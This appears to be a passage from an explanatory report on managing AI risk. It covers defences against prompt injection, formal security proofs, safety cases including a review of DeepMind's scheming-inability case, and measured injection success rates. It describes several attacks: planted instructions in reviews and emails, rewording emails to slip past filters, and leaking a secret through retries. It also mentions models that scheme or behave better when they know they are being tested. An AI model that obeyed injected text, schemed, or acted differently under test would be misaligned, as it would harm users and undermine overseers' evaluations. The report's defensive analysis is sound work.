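| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Untrusted text cannot add an action | The model cannot change its plan after seeing the results | Untrusted text can change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
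| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document affects only its own answer | The task has to split into independent pieces | A document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual model: one model uses tools but reads no untrusted text, while another reads it but has no tools | Untrusted text cannot call a tool | Some tasks do not divide this way | The text that the second model produces may be false or malicious |
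| Code, then execute: the model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted text | Untrusted text cannot change the program | The model cannot judge whether the results answer the question | Untrusted text can still alter what the program sends |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The request cannot manipulate the reply | The reply cannot reflect the user's exact wording | The request can still influence the first step |

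Suppose the mail-order company chooses the second design, and a customer asks whether a tent is waterproof. The chatbot plans to read the tent's reviews and then answer. A planted review can't add a step that emails an address to a stranger, but the company still has to manage the risk that the review makes the answer false. For example, the review could claim that the maker has recalled the tent and that customers must pay a fee on another website to get a refund.

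The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It combines the dual model with a program that the trusted model writes, and it tracks where each piece of data came from. If a policy forbids sending account details to outsiders, CaMeL blocks an email containing them even when the program includes a step to send it.

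The protection can make an agent much less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. The paper's own agent, with its checks on, did about as well as CaMeL did without them, so better engineering can recover much of the loss. A poorly fitted restriction can do worse. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a privilege control called Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with results, with no measurable fall in successful attacks. The researchers tested their own adaptation of Progent, so the result may not hold for other versions.

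### Proofs and their assumptions

The case for a mathematical guarantee is that testing has limits. If 1,000 test attacks fail, the next one may still succeed, and attackers will keep looking for it. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A computer can check each step of the proof, so a company need not trust the mathematician.

The traditional property to prove is noninterference. If the chatbot runs twice with the same reviews but a different customer address in its records, the attacker must see exactly the same thing both times, whatever the reviews contain. The attacker can then learn nothing about the address. Dongol argues that this is too strict for a useful agent. For example, a user might authorise a calendar assistant to tell anyone who requests a meeting when the user is free. The assistant would fail the test because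 it discloses private information, even though the user authorised it to.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary twin that does the same task under the same controls but never obeys an injected instruction. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to tell apart any two secrets that the twin would keep indistinguishable. One way to achieve this is a "fence". As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. Dongol gives computer-checked proofs that such a fence prevents extra leaks however the attacker words the text. The result assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single action, that whether the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

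This fence stops an agent from sending an email after reading a review, even when its task requires it. The proof doesn't reflect this loss, because the twin loses the same ability. As Dongol points out, a control that blocks every action would pass the security test perfectly, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

The usual objection is that a proof covers only its model of the world. Dongol lists seven assumptions that the real system must satisfy. One is that attackers can't observe what happens inside the system. Showing a customer the chatbot's answer therefore must not load an image from an attacker's server, because the request for the image could carry the customer's address. Another is that attackers can't write to sources the system trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't be treated as trusted. The proofs also don't cover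 attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking anything, such as a planted review that causes a false refund.

CaMeL has had this kind of problem. Garby and colleagues found that its tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop, which CaMeL doesn't track. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can make the system keep retrying can recover the whole secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for their own system that covers agents that write and run code, but an agent built on it still failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

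A security definition can also be weaker than it sounds. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell a stranger whether a guess at a four-digit code is right, and an injection makes it send the code itself. Dongol shows that the agent still counts as secure under his basic definition, because the normal task could already distinguish any two codes, given the right guess. Yet the attacker has learned from one message what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol adds a stricter definition, but a manager who heard only that the agent was "provably secure" wouldn't know which definition the proof used.

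Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" go further and aim to prove limits on what an AI system does to the outside world. They need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a proof that the system avoids them. Engineers can write down the reach and speed of a robot arm behind a fence, but it is much harder for them to list every way a chatbot's advice could hurt someone, and the proof does not cover any harms they leave out.

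This objection rules out a claim of zero risk, but a proof can still be useful. A proof with clear assumptions replaces an endless search for attacks with a short list of things to inspect. For example, the mail-order company can't check every review that an attacker might write, but it can check whether its chatbot loads images from outside. The company still needs risk assessment to judge how likely each assumption is to fail.

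### A hundred thousand flaws

AI systems also run on ordinary software, where more flaws are discovered than any organisation could fix at once. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck figures reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

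In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) explains that VulnCheck calculated this percentage by dividing the 495 flaws it newly confirmed as exploited in the first half of the year, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in those six months. The percentage is therefore not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. That share may rise, since evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later.

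Attacks have not grown as fast as the number of published flaws. Attackers now exploit about 200 flaws each half-year within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. But for exploited flaws, the median time from publication to confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited 23% of these flaws on or before the day of publication, when many users had no chance to install a fix. Google's researchers, who count differently, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

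An organisation that treats every flaw as equally urgent will spend most of its time on flaws that nobody attacks. If the mail-order company's only administrator can install 20 updates a week and 60 arrive, installing them in order of arrival could leave the worst flaw open for weeks. In June CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. The ranking depends on whether attackers can reach the affected system from the internet, whether they already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Cornelißen reports that in the worst cases agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

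The argument from volume has limits. A company can learn little about the flaw on its own server from an average over 100,000 flaws. Attackers also target AI products. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the half-year, and saw attackers break into Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and steal login details. The argument is also a better excuse for users of software than for its makers. A shop can't rewrite its database program, but the company that sells the program can remove a whole class of flaws, as parameterised queries showed.

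### Prohibition as avoidance

The simplest way to reach zero risk is to forbid a use, which risk management calls avoidance. David C advises organisations to do this when he tells them to reconsider language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. The six agencies advise a narrower form of avoidance, keeping agents away from sensitive work. In both cases, somebody has to assess the risk before deciding what to avoid.

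Governments can make that decision for everyone. A recent example is the EU's ban on nudification apps, which addresses harm that people do with AI rather than attacks on AI systems. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which forbid selling or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. They also cover child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

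A company can't escape the EU ban on nudification apps by showing that its app rarely causes distress or that many users enjoy it. In ordinary risk management, by contrast, a company may weigh benefits against harm. The ban may rest less on an estimate of risk than on the view that each image these apps produce wrongs the person in it. General image generators can also produce intimate pictures, and Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that their providers must include "adequate technical safeguards" against this, such as abuse detection. For these systems, someone still has to judge how often the safeguards can fail and still count as adequate.

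A ban also does not remove the harm by itself. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but a ban can make every nudification service unlawful long before the images are gone. A ban inside an organisation can fail similarly, by driving employees to shadow AI.

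### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for refusing any risk is strongest where the harm would be irreversible. Risk management depends on learning from mistakes. A company suffers a loss, finds the cause and improves its defences. People killed in the first accident cannot benefit from the improvement, and if the harm is large enough, nobody may be left to make one. Estimates are also least reliable for disasters that have never happened. Small risks also add up over time. A one-in-100 chance of catastrophe each year becomes a chance of about 40% over 50 years if the years are independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A manager who accepts the risk one year at a time may never notice the cumulative chance.

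The main reply is that refusing to use an AI system can also cause deaths. Suppose a hospital is considering a system that warns nurses when a patient's heart is about to fail. An attacker could suppress a warning and cause a patient's death. Without the system, patients die because no nurse notices in time. A rule against any risk of irreversible harm forbids both options, so it can't help the hospital choose. The hospital has to compare how many patients are likely to die under each option, choose the one with fewer likely deaths, and then make it safer.

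The rule also needs a threshold. Almost anything a hospital does has some tiny chance of killing someone, so a literal ban on such risks would close it. Once the rule's supporters exempt a one-in-a-billion chance, they have set an acceptance criterion, though a very strict one. Established safety regulation has its own ways of setting such criteria, including ALARP, the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

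The reply works against zero risk as a general rule, but it is weaker in some cases. The hospital's patients stand to gain from the system that endangers them. If the people at risk gain nothing, or if little would be lost by waiting a few years for better protection, the benefit may be too small to justify risking an irreversible loss, and refusing is reasonable. An organisation can often refuse one action and keep the rest of the system. For example, the hospital could let the AI system warn the nurses but give it no means of changing a patient's medication.

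## Safety cases compared with risk management

An organisation that can't rule out harm from an AI system, but wants to use it anyway, can argue that the system is safe enough. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and oil industries have written such arguments for decades and call them safety cases. A safety case depends on risk management. Its writers take most of their material from a risk assessment, and they also need a criterion for how much risk is acceptable, which they can't get from the argument itself.

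### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. Under this definition, the argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it applies to one use of the system in one setting. A safety case for a chatbot that answers questions about shoe sizes therefore doesn't cover the same chatbot once it can issue refunds.

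*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot send email to strangers". Evidence is something that establishes relevant facts, such as a test result or a server's settings. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors usually split a large claim into sub-claims, each with its own argument and evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The author has to answer each defeater, change the case or admit that the doubt remains.

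The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Test results can't support that claim without an explanation of why a model that fails the tests would also fail at attacks the tests don't cover.

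British nuclear operators were the first to write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction to 1965, and Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, an article by a risk consultancy, traces the idea to that year's Nuclear Installations Act. Regulations of 1992 extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas installations, and carmakers, healthcare providers and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. Safety cases suit regulators that set goals and leave the methods to the company. A plant that chooses its own valves, for example, has to explain why they are good enough, whereas a regulator that specifies the valves only has to check them.

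Engineers start a safety case while designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They often draw it as a diagram. By 2014, about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in a diagram format called Goal Structuring Notation.

### Two documents for one email agent

Suppose the mail-order company wants an AI agent to answer its customer-service inbox. The agent reads email from anyone who writes in, looks up orders and sends replies, so an attacker could send it an email with hidden instructions. A risk register, the list of risks that an organisation keeps as it goes through the management cycle, might look like this:

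| Risk | Likelihood and severity before treatment | Treatment | Residual risk | Risk owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the agent disclose a customer's details to an attacker | Likely, high | Limit whom the agent can write to and which records it can open | Low | Head of customer service |
| Someone poses as a customer and obtains a refund | Possible, medium | Staff approve refunds | Low | Head of finance |
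| The agent gives a customer false information | Likely, low | Staff check a sample of replies | Medium | Head of customer service |

The company could also write a safety case. This one covers only the first row of the register:

- **Main claim:** While the agent answers the customer-service inbox with its present permissions, the risk that hidden instructions make it disclose one customer's details to someone else is acceptably low.
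- **Sub-claim 1:** The agent can write only to the address on the account it is dealing with. *Argument:* the mail server enforces this rule, and the agent can't change the server. *Evidence:* the server's settings and a log of blocked test messages.
- **Sub-claim 2:** The agent can't open another customer's record. *Argument:* an ordinary program, outside the AI model, matches the sender to an account and unlocks that record alone. *Evidence:* the program's code and a log of failed attempts to open other records.
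- **Sub-claim 3:** The agent has no other way to send information out. *Argument:* email and order look-up are its only tools. *Evidence:* the list of tools and a record of its network traffic.
- **Defeater, answered:** An attacker can forge a customer's address. The reply would still go to the real customer.
- **Defeater, left open:** An attacker may already control a customer's mailbox. The company accepts this risk because such an attacker can read the customer's old order confirmations anyway.

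The register is more useful for deciding what to do first. Its author has to consider several risks, compare them and name someone responsible for each. The safety case's author has to explain why the treatment turns a high risk into a low one, which the register's author doesn't, and also has to describe the agent's job and admit which doubts remain. But someone could write a flawless safety case about leaked addresses without mentioning refund fraud.

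The safety case gives a reviewer more to challenge than the register does. A reviewer who disagrees with the register's "low" can ask for reasons or offer a different rating. With the safety case, the reviewer can check whether the three sub-claims are enough to establish the main claim. They are not, because if the agent keeps notes from earlier emails, it could copy one customer's address into its reply to the next customer without opening any record. The company now has to show that the agent retains nothing from earlier emails, or withdraw the main claim.

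Risk registers and safety cases also differ in who bears the burden of proof. A register lists only the risks somebody has thought of, so an agent that nobody has examined has an empty register and looks safe. If a company needs a safety case before launch, the agent stays switched off until the company has argued that it is safe, and missing evidence counts against launching. This works only if somebody has the power to reject a weak case. If the directors have already announced the launch date, the burden has no practical effect. Risk management can also put the burden on the company, for example if its directors require every agent to pass certain tests before launch.

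### Risk management inside a safety case

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York write that risk management "informs and underpins" a safety case. Engineers go through the risk management cycle and record what they did, and the safety case then presents this work as an argument that other people can challenge. Without that work, the safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its authors had already decided.

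Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the safety cases that researchers have proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These safety cases concern the harm a model might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than attacks on AI systems. Feakins and colleagues find that this research concentrates on the decision to deploy, when the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. In their view, AI developers should likewise base their safety cases on their earlier decisions, such as what they removed from the training data, and on what they will do after release.

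In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommended that developers start writing safety cases and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. They justified this partly by pointing out that safety-critical industries already use safety cases. If AI developers borrow the name but not the methods, the experience of those industries no longer supports the recommendation.

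Feakins and colleagues sketch their preferred approach, which is ordinary risk treatment documented in an order that a reviewer can follow. Their example is the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model picks up relevant knowledge from its training data, which are too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The developer records each step, and a risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

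Lee and colleagues gave the best reply two months earlier. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can analyse most of its failures in advance, whereas developers train a language model to predict text and discover afterwards what it can do. The model's behaviour also changes with the instructions and tools that a company gives it, and a supplier may update it without notice. A reviewer can learn much less from the model's design records than from those of an aircraft engine, so a safety case has to rely more on observing what the model does.

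This explains why tests must count for more with AI than with aircraft, but it isn't a reason to leave out everything else. A developer may be unable to predict a model's abilities from its training data, but it knows which data it removed, who could alter the model and whether it went ahead after a warning. Ziosi and colleagues also find that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit poorly with established risk management. The criticism applies less to a company that only uses a model. In the email agent's safety case, for example, all three sub-claims depend on restrictions that the company designed itself, not on how the model behaves.

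### A score of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.25

Lee and colleagues give a short example of a statistical argument. An organisation has a new AI system for analysing processes, and its threshold for acceptable risk is 0.25. It estimates the system's risk score at 0.18 from tests and field data. Because this is below the threshold, it considers the system acceptable for deployment.

The logic is sound, but it depends on two numbers, the system's score and the organisation's threshold. The evidence supports the score, and a reviewer could ask how the organisation measured it and how far off it might be. If the true score could plausibly be 0.27, the system may not pass. No test of the system can support the threshold. Another organisation with a threshold of 0.15 would reject the same system on the same evidence, and neither would have made a mistake in its reasoning. The example also leaves open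 what the score measures, and a 0.18 probability of a wrong invoice is a very different risk from a 0.18 probability of a death.

Real safety cases have the same weakness as this simple example. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI, and found that the studies often underspecified the criteria for acceptability. Many authors argue that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing that the baseline is safe. Others argue that the system follows a safety framework and that no system following it poses unacceptable risk. Someone who doubts the framework has no reason to accept that conclusion.

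Lee and colleagues want every safety case that uses a threshold or comparison to state it explicitly. A reader can then see it and object to it. But stating a criterion doesn't justify it, and neither does careful reasoning in the rest of the document. The word "acceptably" in the email agent's main claim has the same problem. The law, a regulator or the company's own policy has to define it before the argument can succeed or fail.

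### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case also concerns harm that a model might do, here by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The model would have to avoid detection as skilfully as the most skilled humans, and it would have to understand its own situation.

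Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts, so as not to influence one another. They then checked each step of the logic, listed defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and worked out their own routes to severe harm. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. Their method, Assurance 2.0, aims for a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Such a case can still allow some risk, since a reviewer could have no serious doubt that a system fails once in 1,000 uses.

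Some of the defeaters concern the wording. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but its argument covered only scheming. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scope of deployment greatly affects how much damage the model could do.

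Other defeaters concern the reasoning. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need the same skill. The reviewers cited two accidents in response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody needed to hide what they were doing in either case. The Knight Capital loss is too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' definition, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute a claim that such harm can't happen.

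DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself. For example, a model can act faster than people can check its work, and a company under economic pressure might oversee AI less strictly than it oversees employees. DeepMind considered these points important but expected its safety case to hold for the near future. The reviewers infer that it accepted these defeaters as residual risks. They object that DeepMind neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

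The reviewers formally recommend that a doubt may remain if someone has assessed the risk it represents, told the people concerned and accepted it. This is more practical than their statement elsewhere that nobody can accept the residual risks while defeaters remain unmitigated. Taken literally, that statement would block almost any real system, since somebody can always raise another doubt. The open defeater about stolen mailboxes in the email agent's case should be handled as the formal recommendation describes, but the company has so far given only a reason, without an estimate or a named risk owner.

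The reviewers didn't assess how confident anyone should be in DeepMind's main claim, because they consider that most useful once a case is logically sound and its authors have dealt with the defeaters, and this case wasn't at that stage. They also looked for the documents that normally accompany a safety case, such as a hazard log, a risk reduction target and an estimate of residual risk. They found three informal descriptions of how a model might sabotage DeepMind's work, but no targets or estimate. This supports Feakins and colleagues' view that a safety case is weak without risk management behind it.

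The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't see unpublished documents. They also judged the safety case as support for a decision to deploy the model, although DeepMind may have meant it as research. They say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. Most of the defeaters about wording and logic still apply because they don't depend on inside information or on the purpose of the case. For example, DeepMind could have defined severe harm more clearly with very little effort.

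### Bias, paperwork and hazards that nobody listed

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the RAF Nimrod. On 2 September 2006, one of these aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and 14 people died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) attributes the deeper causes to organisation and management. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which the military had outsourced. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) says that it "missed obvious risks" and that, among other faults, it was too long, had too little input from the aircraft's operators and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

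Haddon-Cave's official review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of reassurance. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that some AI researchers now recommend writing a risk case alongside a safety case, although risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, also kept the name "safety case", but its guide for inspectors has an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case and another on common problems.

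Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) raises a similar objection to safety cases about catastrophic risks from AI companies' models. Greenblatt expects that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will look less hard for evidence that it isn't, especially if the company would release the model anyway. He proposes that companies instead publish risk reports, which gather the strongest evidence for and against danger, including past incidents and employees' views, and need not reach a conclusion.

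Greenblatt also gives the main counterargument. Evidence about powerful AI will be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger. This scarcity is a reason to stop if companies must prove safety, but a reason to go ahead if critics must prove danger. He agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to stop them. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, with criticism published beside it.

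That combination is better than either document alone, and its name doesn't matter much. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's post doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors more candid. Who reads the document and what they can do about it probably matter more. Barrett and colleagues began by trying to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, which is a direct way to counter the authors' bias. But one round took about four person-months, which is a long time for a developer in a hurry to release its next model.

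Safety cases can also require a lot of paperwork. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* says that an offshore safety case is 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers it protects will ever read it. It suggests a single line of justification where a risk is already low enough. Risk reports can be long too, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that the first one from the AI developer Anthropic ran to 104 pages. The mail-order company's safety case fits on one page because it makes one claim about one agent, which is a reasonable length for a company with no safety engineers. A company with 30 agents should probably keep a register for all of them and write safety cases only for the few that could do serious damage.

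An author also can't argue about a hazard that nobody has thought of. The email agent's safety case left out the agent's notes until a reviewer raised them. A register can have the same gap, but the gap is harder to notice in a safety case, because a tidy argument with a firm conclusion looks complete. Reviewers can reduce the problem by listing hazards before they read the author's list, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. The LessWrong commentary proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section, in which the company explains why it left out certain risks. Neither method finds every hazard, but the author can at least limit the claim to the hazards that the company examined and say when someone must look for hazards again.

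### Why attackers make the argument harder

A security case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but about deliberate attack. The email agent's safety case is really a security case, because it concerns a person who wants the agent to fail. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), one of several works on the subject from the car industry, reports no noticeable difference in form between security cases and other assurance cases applied to security, but the evidence is difficult.

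If engineers know how often fuel pipes of a certain type leak, they can estimate how often the next one will. An attacker, however, looks for weaknesses and chooses the conditions. Suppose a company's AI agent reads customer emails, and one email in 10,000 would get past its defences. If customers wrote such emails only by accident, the company might see one every few months. But an attacker who finds the right wording can send it 10,000 times in an afternoon, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk.

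The evidence also goes out of date. Metal fatigue works the same way from year to year, but someone may publish a new form of prompt injection tomorrow. A log of failed attacks would then cover only the old forms. Sub-claims about the mail server stay valid longer because they don't depend on the wording of the attack. Attackers may still find a flaw in the server, so the company has to reopen the case when it learns of one.

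Openness also helps attackers, although reviewers can't criticise an argument they haven't read. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) warns that a transparent safety argument gives attackers a clear "blueprint" of a system's weaknesses. In the email agent's case, an attacker who read the open defeater would know to steal a customer's mailbox. Organisations usually share safety information widely but treat threat analyses as sensitive, so a security case often has fewer critics than a safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers show restricted evidence to trusted outside reviewers, and tell the public that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. This allows some scrutiny, but customers have to trust the choice of reviewers.

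Even those reviewers can be hard to find. Johnson and Kelly report that a lack of skills is one of the most consistent problems in security, although many methods assume a qualified analyst. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to combine them. For the email agent, the company would need someone who understands mail servers, language models and structured arguments, and a small retailer is unlikely to employ one.

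*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that ISO 21434, a standard for road vehicles, requires cybersecurity arguments. AI security has no equivalent at national level. None of the guidance from France, Singapore, the United States, Japan, the UK or the six agencies that advised on AI agents requires a safety or security case, and neither does ETSI's European standard. The UK code comes closest. It requires a threat analysis and a written justification from an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but it does not require an argument that the whole system is acceptably secure.

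Interest in safety cases for AI has come mainly from people concerned about harm caused by models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues note that developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review safety cases. Until governments can review security cases for AI, requiring one from every organisation would mostly produce documents that nobody checks.

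## Estimating the risk that remains

A company has to estimate how much risk remains after its protective measures, whether it keeps a risk register or writes a safety case. The arithmetic is simple, but finding good enough numbers to put into it is much harder, particularly when the harm depends on what an attacker decides to do.

### Expected loss for an email agent

The usual estimate for attacks multiplies three numbers:

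expected annual loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a company's email agent can open any customer's record and issue refunds. Attackers send it 20 prompt injections a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the company £400,000. (All the figures for this agent are invented.) On average the company suffers one successful attack a year, so its expected loss is £400,000 a year.

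The company is considering two protective measures. A filter would catch most of the malicious emails and cut the attack success rate to 1%. Alternatively, reducing the agent's privileges would leave the success rate unchanged but lower the cost of each successful attack to £10,000.

| Protection | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss with 20 attempts | Expected loss with 200 attempts |
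|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | £400,000 | £400,000 | £4,000,000 |
| Filter | 1% | £400,000 | £80,000 | £800,000 |
| Fewer privileges | 5% | £10,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 |
| Both | 1% | £10,000 | £2,000 | £20,000 |

A tenfold rise in attempts multiplies every row by ten, so it doesn't change which measure is better. But attackers can also raise the likelihood of success by rewording their emails until the filter misses them, which could push the success rate back up to 5% or higher. Rewording can't get them past a refund limit that an ordinary program enforces, so the limit caps the loss from every attempt. If all 200 attempts succeeded, the company would lose £80 million with the filter and £2 million with the reduced privileges.

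The company can work out such a limit from its own rules. If a program caps refunds at £100 each and 50 a day, and staff check the accounts every two days, an attacker can take up to £10,000 before anyone notices. That figure covers only the company's own losses, so the company should estimate the harm to customers separately. For tools without a limit, David C advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the unrestricted agent, that probably means copying the whole customer database.

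The loss in a given year can differ a lot from this average. If the 20 attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the company loses nothing in 36% of years and at least £800,000 in 26% of them. With the filter, the expected loss is £80,000, but the company loses nothing in about 82% of years and at least £400,000 in the rest.

The company will therefore learn slowly from its own experience. Even before it bought the filter, it had a 36% chance of a year without a successful attack, so one such year afterwards is weak evidence that the filter works. Its logs may also omit attempts that nobody recognised. The company will probably look at published tests for the success rate.

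### Published success rates for prompt injection

AI developers now report how often prompt injection succeeds against their models. In Anthropic's July 2026 safety tests for Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Results that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6, from February, varied much more with the setting.

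| Model | Setting | Size of test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
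| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |

Attackers clearly succeed more often when they keep trying, but a company can't calculate how much more often from the success rate for a single attempt. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 86% of cases within ten attempts. In the test, they had succeeded in only 78.6% after 200. Some cases probably took very few attempts, while in others every attempt failed. A company that expects determined attackers needs a test with many attempts, and should check whether the rate a supplier quotes is for one attempt or many.

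Some risk may also remain when no test attack succeeds. A test of 129 random scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 2.3%. At a 2.3% success rate, the unprotected email agent would have an expected loss of £184,000 a year. Real attackers also look for weaknesses the testers didn't cover.

The systems tested also differ from a company's own. The Decoder's account of Opus 5 concerns Anthropic's own software, whereas a company connects the model to its own mailbox, records and tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded directly through the chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is how most attacks reach an email agent. The attack success rate in a test can also be too high, because the model may obey a malicious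 instruction that the company's mail server would have blocked.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Their main concern is that tests could miss dangerous abilities, but tests would also understate how often prompt injection succeeds if models are more careful when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

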